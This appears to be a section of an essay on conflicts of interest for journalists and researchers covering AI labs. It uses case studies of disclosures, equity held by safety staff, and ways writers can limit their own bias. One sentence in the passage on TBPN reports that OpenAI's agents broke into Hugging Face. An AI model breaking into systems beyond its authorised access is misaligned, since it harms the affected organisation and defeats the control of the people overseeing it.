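Disclosure has worked better in other experiments. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest turned it down more often if they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could also make advice less biased when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting the client first, apparently because it reminded them of that duty. A disclosure rule is therefore most useful when a journalist can still refuse a grant or sell shares. A journalist already married to an employee of the company can't turn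 the conflict down, so the newsroom's norms matter more.

Readers also find it hard to discount by the right amount. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked 269 American doctors to judge summaries of drug trials that varied in quality and funding. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if its manufacturer had funded the trial, and they marked down rigorous trials about as much as weak ones. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) found the opposite problem at a journal of emergency medicine, where showing reviewers the authors' conflicts of interest made almost no difference to their ratings. Knowing about the conflicts didn't tell the doctors or reviewers how much the work had suffered.

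None of these researchers studied AI journalism. The advisers in the coin experiment were more tempted to mislead than most writers are, since they earned money directly from the listener's mistake and would never meet that listener again. A columnist has the same readers every week, and some of them will notice a slant. The experiments still give a good reason not to treat disclosure as a complete remedy.

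### What a useful disclosure contains

"The author has ties to the AI industry" is honest but nearly useless as a disclosure, because it could describe a founder or someone who once gave a paid talk. To judge how much to discount the writer's claims, a reader needs to know what the tie is, which way it is likely to bias the writer, how large it is, and what the writer has done about it.

The writer with a friend at the lab might disclose the tie without identifying the friend by putting this note above the article: "A close friend of mine works on safety testing at this lab, so I have a reason to think well of it. My friend was not a source for this article. An editor with no link to the lab chose the outside experts I interviewed. I own no shares in any AI company."

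A writer can disclose the rough size of a financial tie without giving an exact figure. In *Disclosure Statement*, Lee writes that blogging for Forbes provided less than 20 per cent of his income during the years he did it, and that The Washington Post was his only significant source of income while he worked there. Readers learn more from this than from a list of employers, and Lee reveals very little about his finances.

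Where a disclosure appears also matters. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* discloses that two foundations have sponsored the publication's projects and that one of them has invested in the publication. The disclosure is in a sentence about one chief executive's calls to nearly a dozen other foundation heads, so a reader can hardly miss it. A separate ethics page has room for more detail, but readers who arrive from social media may never open it. The best arrangement is probably a short disclosure in the article with a link to the full account.

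Writers who decide case by case whether to disclose a tie can also forget, or persuade themselves that a particular article doesn't count. The New York Times had promised that its columnist Nicholas Kristof would disclose when someone he reported on had donated to his campaign for governor of Oregon. Tani (2026), in *New York Times’ Kristof quoted former campaign donors in columns*, reported that Kristof had nevertheless quoted former donors. A campaign can have thousands of donors, too many for a writer to remember, but an editor could have checked each name against a list before publication.

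### Casey Newton's fiancé

Casey Newton founded the technology newsletter Platformer and often writes about AI. According to Platformer's *Ethics policy*, his partner started work as a software engineer at Anthropic in January 2025, and the couple got engaged in February 2026. Newton writes that his partner found the job independently and that Anthropic didn't know about the relationship when it considered the application. That matters because a company that knew about such a relationship could hire a journalist's partner in the hope of friendlier coverage.

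Newton lists several safeguards. His fiancé will not pass on confidential information or act as a source, and does not work on the product and policy questions that Newton mainly covers. The couple live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep separate finances. Newton owns no individual stocks. He emails the disclosure to every new subscriber, links to it in each edition, and promises to put a link at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry.

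He has gone further than that promise at least once. *What was Hard Fork?* (Newton, 2026), his farewell to a podcast he co-hosted for The New York Times, opens with the line "This column mentions AI. My fiancé works at Anthropic," so readers learn about the tie without clicking on anything.

Newton put a similar disclosure on *Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?* (Newton, 2026), a column about Meta. Many writers would have left it out when writing about a company their partner doesn't work for. But Meta competes with Anthropic, so the tie could make him harsher towards Meta. He called Meta's new virtual-reality glasses amazing and suggested that the company might be getting ahead of itself with its wider vision. The praise is little help in judging bias, since good glasses do Anthropic no obvious harm. His comments on Meta's AI are more useful to a reader worried about the tie.

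Newton clearly meets the second half of the Society of Professional Journalists' rule, on disclosing conflicts. Whether he meets the first half, on avoiding them, depends on what "unavoidable" means for someone who runs a small technology publication. He could hardly stop covering AI, but he could hand investigations of Anthropic to someone else. His policy doesn't name any kind of story he will step aside from.

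Newton's safeguards also lack a check that the Times and Reuters rules rely on, an editor or manager who can overrule the journalist. Because Newton owns the publication, he decides whether the safeguards are strong enough and whether he has followed them. He invites readers to suggest improvements, which helps, but they can't see what he leaves out of a column. An outside editor could review his Anthropic coverage once or twice a year and publish a short verdict.

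Newton also doesn't say in the policy whether his fiancé holds Anthropic equity. He probably does, since many technology companies pay engineers partly in shares. Keeping separate finances reduces Newton's interest in those shares but doesn't end it, because when one member of a couple who live together becomes rich, both usually benefit. Marriage could strengthen that interest, because in California and some other states, what either spouse earns while married belongs to both unless they agree otherwise. Newton could clear up most of this without giving an amount by adding a sentence such as "My fiancé owns Anthropic shares, and I have no claim on them."

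If the couple keep Newton's promise about confidential information, he has a partner's reasons for loyalty but none of the inside knowledge that might make up for them. His unsupported opinion of Anthropic's safety culture therefore deserves little weight, like that of any other employee's partner, but readers can take his reporting on a document that anyone can read almost at face value.

The disclosure will also have to reach listeners. NPR (2026) announced in September that Newton and his co-host, Kevin Roose, would launch *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly podcast about AI, and that NPR's member stations would get a radio version in early 2027. Radio listeners can't follow a link to a disclosure, and those who tune in late would miss one at the start. The hosts would have to mention the tie aloud, ideally just before they discuss Anthropic or a rival.

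### Jasmine Sun's residency

Jasmine Sun writes about AI and Silicon Valley culture. In an announcement dated 17 November 2026, the New York Times said she would write a weekly AI newsletter for its Opinion section and help shape editorials on technology (reproduced in Editor & Publisher, *The New York Times announces new hires in Opinion*). Earlier that year she had received money from Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that was set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and owns shares in Anthropic.

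The funder confirms both links. In January, Omidyar Network (2026) named Sun one of nine Reporters in Residence, who would spend six months covering technology and society. Its advertisement for the programme, *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, offered each reporter $8,000 a month until mid-July and $2,000 for travel, or $50,000 in all. In a separate statement, Omidyar Network announced that it had bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It paid $1.5 million, according to ImpactAlpha.

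On 18 November, the day after the announcement, the Times published Sun's essay about what Anthropic's employees believe and whether the company could keep to its safety mission after listing. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 that day. ifeng's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a complaint by the American financial blog ZeroHedge that the essay did not disclose the residency or Omidyar's stake. ZeroHedge has a reputation for alarmist stories, so this claim is less certain than the grant and the shares. Anyone with a copy of the essay as first published can check it.

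Omidyar Network replied that its residents have full editorial autonomy. ZeroHedge's article included no response from the Times. ifeng also noted that there was no direct evidence of any investor interfering with Sun's work, and nobody seems to have produced any since.

Sun acknowledges the grant on her website, where she thanks the residency programme by name, along with other supporters. She also says there that she works without outside editorial oversight and belongs to no "camp" in debates about AI, but she doesn't mention Omidyar's Anthropic shares. To make the connection, a Times reader would have had to find both her website and the funder's statement about the shares.

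The tie matters less because the residency had ended four months earlier and Sun now had a job that made her less dependent on grants. But $50,000 is a lot of money for a freelance writer, and Omidyar Network also asked residents to check in with its team about twice a month and to publish roughly one piece a month. It promised to have no editorial discretion over those pieces. That protects the text of an article, but the funder had still chosen which journalists and subjects to support.

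It is unclear which way the tie is likely to bias Sun's essay. Omidyar's shares gain value if Anthropic does well, and when Omidyar bought them it praised Anthropic's "commitment to transparency, accountability, and safety", which is close to the essay's subject. Yet Omidyar Network wanted its 2026 residents to scrutinise the concentration of power in AI, and Omidyar Network (2025) acknowledged that its reporters might criticise their funder. A resident hoping to please such a funder might well be tougher on a powerful AI company. The essay's judgements seem to warrant a small to medium discount, and quotations that other people can confirm a smaller one.

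The size of the funder's stake also needs care. ifeng put it at more than $55 million when trading opened. At $83 each, 50,000 shares would be worth only about $4 million, so ifeng's figure can be right only if Anthropic has since split its shares. It almost certainly has, because the three foundations that bought together in 2024 paid about $30 a share, and at that price the shares the co-founders now hold would have been worth about $50 billion, far more than the whole company was worth then. Multiplying the old share count by the new price would therefore understate the stake more than tenfold.

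There is a case for disclosure even without proof that the money influenced the essay. Omidyar Network encourages the people it funds to disclose the relationship, and one line would have been enough: "Until July, the writer held a $50,000 residency from Omidyar Network, which owns shares in Anthropic and had no control over this essay." The Times edits and publishes the essays, so its editors share responsibility for asking about such ties. They should also ask about Sun's earlier work, since her April guest essay for the paper appeared during the residency, when the tie was stronger.

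The Guardian had a similar problem with a series that Omidyar funded. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the series first ran without mentioning Omidyar's Anthropic shares. The Guardian later added that Omidyar had announced the purchase in 2024 and that a "strict firewall" separates its funding from editorial decisions. The disclosure covers the tie and the safeguard, but the critics were right that it left out the size of the stake, although the Foundation and the activist it quoted have political reasons to attack The Guardian.

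### Funders and owners

Sun also had a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that supports reporting on AI and publishes Transformer. Its executive director, Cillian Crosson, told ZeroHedge that the grant had paid for an August article about data centres, which disclosed the grant, and not for the Times essay. If so, Tarbell handled that article properly. But Coefficient Giving has given Tarbell more than $4.7 million, according to a Fox News figure that ifeng repeats. Much of Coefficient's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic.

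Tarbell's main safeguard is a firewall between fundraisers and writers. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* states that the publication keeps its editorial independence and speaks only for its own reporters and contributors, not for Tarbell or Tarbell's other grantees. It takes no payment from companies for coverage and discloses the affiliation of anyone from a company who writes an opinion piece. Individual journalists can also make their own disclosures, as Bye did in *AI Journalist* by noting that Open Philanthropy partly funded both the Tarbell Fellowship and Transformer.

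A firewall can stop a funder from changing an article, but not from choosing what to support. As with grants to safety groups, that choice can skew the overall picture even if every reporter is honest. Tarbell could let readers check for this by publishing a list of its grants, with the subject of each and the broad reasons for rejecting other applications.

ZeroHedge's account also pointed out that Transformer's editor had called on 9 November for Jensen Huang to resign from Nvidia, three days before he did. The order of events doesn't show that the article caused the resignation, let alone that a funder asked for it. Transformer had disclosed its main source of funding, and anyone could assess the argument for resignation without knowing who paid the editor.

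An owner has more power than a funder because it can replace the staff. OpenAI bought *TBPN*, so the show's hosts now work for a company whose rivals, critics and regulators they discuss on air. Columbia Journalism Review judged that their analysis stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation, and called this "hardly surprising" given the purchase. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one host, Jordi Hays, talked about the commercial opportunities that fear creates.

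The purchase may not explain that remark. Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast OpenAI doesn't own, was also more interested in the technical details of the break-in than in the legal questions, and the hosts of a programme for investors would naturally look for a business angle. A fairer test would compare how *TBPN* covered OpenAI's failures before and after the sale, and how it covered similar failures at other companies. Until someone does that, listeners should treat the show's praise of OpenAI much as they would treat OpenAI's praise of itself, and pay close attention if the hosts criticise the company.

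### Quoting someone with a tie

A journalist without any ties still has to quote people who have them. Leaving them out would lose some of the best evidence, and quoting them without explanation would pass their bias on to readers. These rules keep the evidence and expose the tie:

1. Ask every source about ties before the interview, including critics and employees of rivals.
2. Put the relevant tie beside the person's name. Readers who meet it twelve paragraphs later have already formed an opinion.
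3. Explain how the person knows. "Ran the tests", "read the report" and "heard about it from a colleague" are very different.
4. Use the person mainly for what they could observe first-hand.
5. Look for a document or a person without the tie to confirm anything important. If there is none, tell readers so.
6. Describe equal ties in equal terms. If an Anthropic engineer is "an employee with shares in the company", an OpenAI engineer who criticises Anthropic should get the same description.
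7. Give the kind of tie even if the source is anonymous, provided that this won't identify them. "A person close to the company" could be its founder or its landlord.
8. Leave out the names of partners and friends who have no public role in the story.

Reporters who share a social circle with their sources also need to agree with them on when a conversation counts as an interview. Bye promises not to report what people say at a house dinner without talking to them first. "On background" means Bye can write about what someone said without identifying them, and "off the record" means not writing about it at all. These agreements protect people from finding their small talk in print. But a reporter who hears something alarming at a party may be unable to use it, and should try to find a document or another witness.

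A quotation that follows these rules might read: "'They finished every test they had planned,' said a former engineer at the lab, who helped run the tests and still owns shares in the company. The lab would not release the results, and no outside group has confirmed them."

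## Limiting one's own bias when one has the tie

Although an editor can reassign a story and a reader can discount a claim, only the person with the tie can correct a slanted belief before passing it on, and that person may not want to. Thinking well of one's friends seems to be part of being a good friend, so a writer who judges a friend's work dispassionately may feel disloyal, and some philosophers think that feeling is partly justified.

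### Does friendship ask us to believe the best?

Keller (2004) argued in *Friendship and Belief* that a good friend sometimes has to be a careless believer. In one example, a nervous poet is about to read at a café where the poetry is usually bad, and hopes a good friend will come. A stranger in the audience would expect more bad poetry. Keller thinks a good friend arrives ready to like the poems, even with no better evidence than the stranger has.

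Sarah Stroud reached a similar view in 2006 by looking at how people respond to bad news about their friends. Suppose someone tells you that your friend Sam slept with a person and then cruelly ignored their calls. You would probably question the story more than if it were about a stranger, and look for a kinder explanation. Even if the facts turned out to be true, you might decide that Sam was frightened rather than cruel. Stroud thinks this response is part of being a friend, not just a common weakness, because friendship involves a commitment to the friend's good character.

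Kunda called this kind of uneven search for evidence motivated reasoning. Keller and Stroud argue that friends sometimes owe each other such a search.

In *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* (2013), Jason Kawall denies that friendship conflicts with epistemic norms. Believing a false accusation against a friend can do serious harm, so a good friend should, out of ordinary caution, want stronger evidence before treating an accusation as true. Kawall also thinks people want their closest friends to accept them, flaws and all, which a friend can do without any false beliefs.

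Another critic points out that lying to a friend puts the friendship at risk. Both people know this, so a friend's word is better evidence than a stranger's and deserves more trust. When bad news about a friend comes from a third person, caring about the friendship is a good reason to double-check the story, but not to believe the kindest version once the checking is done.

A writer with a close friend at an AI lab doesn't have to wait for philosophers to resolve their disagreement about this.

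The friend has a strong reason not to lie to the writer, so the writer can be fairly confident that the friend believes the lab's tests were careful. But the friend may have seen only one team's tests, and may have engaged in the same motivated reasoning as anyone else who works there. A confidentiality agreement may also require the friend to leave things out.

*Reframing Epistemic Partiality* takes the middle position that we owe our friends acceptance rather than belief. Accepting something, in this sense, means keeping a contrary belief from guiding what one thinks and does. Someone who suspects that a friend's account of a quarrel is one-sided might set the suspicion aside and be kind. This does no harm in a private conversation. But a writer with ties to an AI lab who merely accepts that the lab is careful, and then publishes that it is, misleads readers, who will assume that the writer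 believes it.

Keller (2018) later went further in *Belief for Someone Else's Sake*, arguing that in some perfectly good friendships, people are willing to adjust their beliefs for the other's benefit, even if the evidence then supports those beliefs less well. If he is right, the friend benefits, but readers who rely on the belief run a greater risk of being misled, which they never agreed to. Similarly, a court would keep a father off his daughter's jury even though he may do well to believe in her innocence longer than anyone else does.

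If Keller and Stroud are right, readers have more reason to discount what the writer says about the friend, because being a better friend would make the writer less reliable on that subject. Their arguments concern the friend's character and work, not the friend's employer, so loyalty to the friend doesn't oblige the writer to think well of the lab.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Unlike a friendship, a financial tie can be removed by changing how a company pays people. In 2024 a writer on LessWrong pointed out that AI companies pay nearly all their staff partly in equity, including the people who decide whether a model is safe to build and release. That equity will probably lose value if the company stops building or releasing models, so almost everyone responsible for warning about dangerous models could lose a great deal of money by doing so. The writer proposed paying these risk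 evaluators in cash instead.

One objection was the cost. A commenter estimated that the large companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity with cash for a thousand people would cost roughly $600 million a year. But the proposal covered only risk evaluators. At the same rate, a company with 40 of them would need about $24 million a year, a small amount for a company that raises billions.

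Recruitment is a harder problem. A company would have to define exactly who counts as a risk evaluator, and people might hesitate to move into or out of such a job if doing so changed the form of their pay. If the cash were worth less than the equity it replaced, safety work would also become less attractive to good researchers who care about both safety and money.

The most interesting objection was that evaluators should have as much to lose as everyone else. If they hold equity and still recommend stopping a release, their colleagues can see that the decision cost them something. Colleagues may also respect a warning more if it comes from someone they see as one of their own. The proposal's author replied that a company shouldn't need such signals, because if its response to a risk estimate depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, its risk management is already broken.

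The commenter who raised the objection agreed, but didn't expect companies to have good systems, and still concluded that companies should pay risk evaluators in cash. That seems right, because an evaluator's sacrifice can make a warning more persuasive, but equity makes the evaluator less likely to give one.

No leading AI company appears to have adopted the proposal, though Anthropic's scaling policy applies the same principle to outside reviewers.

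### Joe Carlsmith's equity

Joe Carlsmith studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years before he left in November 2025 for Anthropic, where his job was to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that Anthropic could play an important part in such a disaster. He joined because he thought working there might be his best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He also thought Anthropic did more good than harm, but he was less sure of that than he would have liked, and his decision didn't depend on it.

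Carlsmith expected his job at Anthropic to put pressure on his judgement, and described what he would do about it. He had already published his main views on AI, so readers can compare them with what he writes later. He planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with the company, and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares fall. He and the company also agreed that only his writing about his work there would need its approval. He could write freely on other subjects if he made clear that he spoke for himself, though he would keep its communications staff informed.

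He would not promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he might learn something from them. This is reasonable, but learning from colleagues and giving in to them may feel the same.

The person who made the cash proposal asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real. It could bias his judgement, and it could also give him a financial reason to want something that was bad for the world. Refusing the equity would remove much of the conflict, although people can also fear for their salaries. But he could donate a lot of the money, and he valued the security, the freedom to choose later work and the ability to help his family. His best guess was that he should accept the equity for now, keep thinking about it and perhaps give it up later.

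People rarely admit in public that they also want the money for themselves, so his admission makes the rest of his account more believable. The weakness in his plan is that he left the decision for "later", when he would have spent months among people who hold the same shares and his own might be worth much more. The bias he was worried about would then affect his decision about whether to remove it. He planned to consult colleagues, friends and advisers, but colleagues with equity have the same conflict. A fixed date just before his first shares vested would have been a good time to ask people outside the company.

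### Shares or surroundings

Drake Thomas, who worked on training Anthropic's models and held equity in the company, said in the discussion that the shares hardly affected Thomas's decisions. Thomas had pledged half of them to charity, and could not remember ever thinking about their value when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. Giving up the shares would not remove the charitable motive, because colleagues with far more equity would probably donate to similar causes.

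Thomas thought that a person's social and professional surroundings distorted their views far more than equity did, and that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco might matter ten times as much as equity.

Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there. Moore and colleagues' experiments support this, since the advisers in them barely noticed a bias that shifted their estimates by millions of dollars. Thomas accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt the assurance, and listed several other likely sources of bias, including a stable high-status job, a wish not to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know, but still felt quite sure that equity accounted for only a tiny part of the total bias.

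The ranking could be right, but as with Caplan's similar claim about friendship and money, nobody has measured either effect in people like these. Another commenter partly accepted the ranking but drew the opposite practical lesson, that people should refuse the equity and also plan explicitly for the influence of those they spend most time with, and said this applies to pessimists about AI too. This conclusion is better, because a large bias doesn't make a smaller one harmless, and a person can give up shares much more easily than a circle of friends.

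Thomas had considered committing all the equity irrevocably to charity, mainly so that at least one employee would be visibly free of this bias if a crisis came. A commenter suggested that keeping the shares could make a warning more credible, because the speaker would be acting against their own interest. The commenter doubted this would work in public, where many people believe that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. It might work well inside a company, where an employee could tell colleagues, "This will hurt my shares as much as yours, and we should still do it."

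Few people can resign and give up their equity, as Coxon did, whenever they have doubts, so they need smaller measures they can use on an ordinary working day.

### Write down what would change your mind

Trying hard to be fair is not enough. Spamann's reminder to be neutral had no detectable effect, but Babcock and colleagues removed most of the bias by giving students a specific task, listing the weaknesses in their own case, which made them look for problems they would not otherwise have looked for.

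The best time to decide what would change one's mind is before seeing the evidence. A writer with a friend at an AI lab could write, before reading the lab's test report: "I will stop calling the testing careful if the lab released the model before finishing the tests its own policy requires, or if it left a failed test out of the report." The writer should date the note and send it to someone with no tie to the lab, because people easily forget inconvenient conditions.

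This measure fails when the conditions are vague. An interviewer asked Karnofsky what would make him pause if he ran an AI company. Speaking only for himself, he said he would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell what the model wanted, his answer would depend on what a pause could achieve, and he didn't think he could draw that line in advance. He may be right that no simple threshold would work, but his answer leaves the hardest decision to people with equity and colleagues at the company, when they are under the most pressure.

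Someone who can't name a threshold can still commit to a procedure. Carlsmith, for example, could have written down a date for reconsidering his equity and the names of two outsiders whose advice he would publish if he rejected it.

### Ask the same question about a rival

The writer can test a sentence about the lab by replacing its name with a rival's and seeing whether the sentence still seems fair on the same evidence. Suppose the draft says, "The lab delayed the release by ten days, which shows how seriously it takes safety." If a rival had done the same, the writer might have called it a scramble to fix problems it should have found earlier. Either reading could be right, so the draft should report the delay and the reason for it without the praise.

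The evidence for this test is indirect. Dawson and colleagues showed that people reason better when they have a motive to find fault, and thinking about a rival may give them one. That motive can also be too strong. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" that could help justify pushing ahead, and Zarkesh's letter describes something similar. An employee who already distrusts OpenAI will think the swapped sentence sounds wrong, and may take this as proof that the two companies really differ.

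It is better for a writer with a tie to set the standard before judging. When a critic published a long post calling Anthropic untrustworthy, one reader asked whether the comparison was to other AI companies, companies in general, or people in general. The critic thought a short verdict could be fair without specifying that. But a writer who has to name the comparison will find it harder to use a strict standard for one company and a lenient one for another. For example, the writer might define "careful" as finishing planned tests before release and publishing the failures, then check both labs against that definition.

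This works for critics too. A campaigner who condemns Anthropic for dropping a promise should ask whether its rivals ever made the same promise, and whether a company that promises nothing deserves less criticism.

### Let someone else decide

The writer can also give the evidence to someone without a tie and let them reach the verdict. They should see the whole test report and the best criticism of it, and should write down their conclusion before hearing the writer's. Their opinion will be worth very little if the writer shows them only ten favorable pages and asks, "This looks careful, doesn't it?"

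A suitable person can be hard to find, because a fellow journalist may go easy on a colleague's friend. Someone from another field, such as a reporter who covers aircraft safety, may know less about AI but will find it easier to be blunt.

When the tied person's presence would influence the decision, the natural next measure is to step aside altogether. An Open Philanthropy employee resigned from Anthropic's board because the seat conflicted with the funder's work on AI policy. One commentator found this hard to understand and argued that it was a bad sign about Anthropic if a director couldn't comfortably advocate strong regulation. Such resignations do have a drawback, since when people leave a board because they care about regulation, the remaining members may care about it less.

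A writer whose friend ran the tests has less to lose by stepping aside, because another journalist can review them. The writer should say that the friendship is the reason for not covering the tests, or readers may take the silence for approval.

### Turn down the investment or the job

One way to avoid bias from a financial tie is to decline the tie. A long-standing LessWrong commenter turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion. By 2025 Anthropic was planning a round at $170 billion. The commenter didn't want to signal approval of another AI company or of its leaders' views on safety, and also worried about becoming biased in Anthropic's favour, both in what they thought and in what they said.

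Another commenter asked for proof that this had been the real reason, since someone who just expected a poor return might later remember a nobler motive. The first commenter pointed to a remark from 2023, and said they had not raised the worry earlier because it came from a private document of Amodei's, which had seemed rude to discuss. That is decent evidence, though a note from the time of the decision would have been better.

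An early investor in the company argued for investing because the founders would have raised the money anyway and he could spend the profits on AI safety. He admitted that critics had a fair point, but a world in which he had declined didn't seem obviously better to him. He also acknowledged that start-up shares are hard to sell, so the plan would work badly if dangerous AI arrived soon.

Others replied that early backing from people known for caring about safety had helped Anthropic recruit, and that investors who criticise a company may be shut out of its next funding round. One critic suggested that investors with doubts should publish them before they buy, so that anyone could see whether their tone changed afterwards. This is the most useful advice in the discussion for someone who is going to accept the tie anyway, and it takes almost no effort.

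Someone who refuses a tie and passes up a fortune has a reason to keep believing that the company was dangerous, because otherwise the sacrifice was pointless. They also give up any influence and knowledge the tie would have brought. Still, if the friend offers the writer a chance to buy shares, or an introduction to the lab's well-paid communications team, the writer should say no or stop covering the lab.

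### Add a conflict note

Forum commenters usually have no editor, so they have to write their own disclosures. The reader who asked what "untrustworthy" meant had also criticised an earlier post by the same critic about a biotechnology start-up. The reader disclosed in a note that the start-up's founders were friends whom the reader had encouraged to enter the field. The reader was also friends with someone else the critic had attacked, and had recently donated to that person's organisation. In a later edit, the reader added that about two-thirds of their net worth was in OpenAI shares, which could gain slightly if the start-up did well.

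This note is unusually specific, but it connects the shares only to the start-up. The discussion was mainly about Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. The shares therefore gave the reader a mild reason to welcome the attack on Anthropic rather than question it, though most people would have to stop and think to see this.

The note also couldn't make the rest of the comment fair. The reader had speculated that the critic's Russian background might explain the critic's suspicion of powerful institutions, and others objected that this had nothing to do with the facts. Someone who discloses an interest still has to argue well.

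In experiments, advisers sometimes gave more slanted advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. The writer should therefore finish the article before adding the disclosure note, then reread the article for anything that now seems too generous. The writer can also use the note to report the results of the other measures: "A close friend works on testing at this lab. I asked a colleague with no ties to the lab to read the test report. She thought the testing was less thorough than I did, and I have used her assessment."

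The writer should tell the friend about this before the article appears. The friend may be hurt that the writer won't vouch for the lab. The writer can honestly answer that the friend's work may be excellent and that someone else should judge it.
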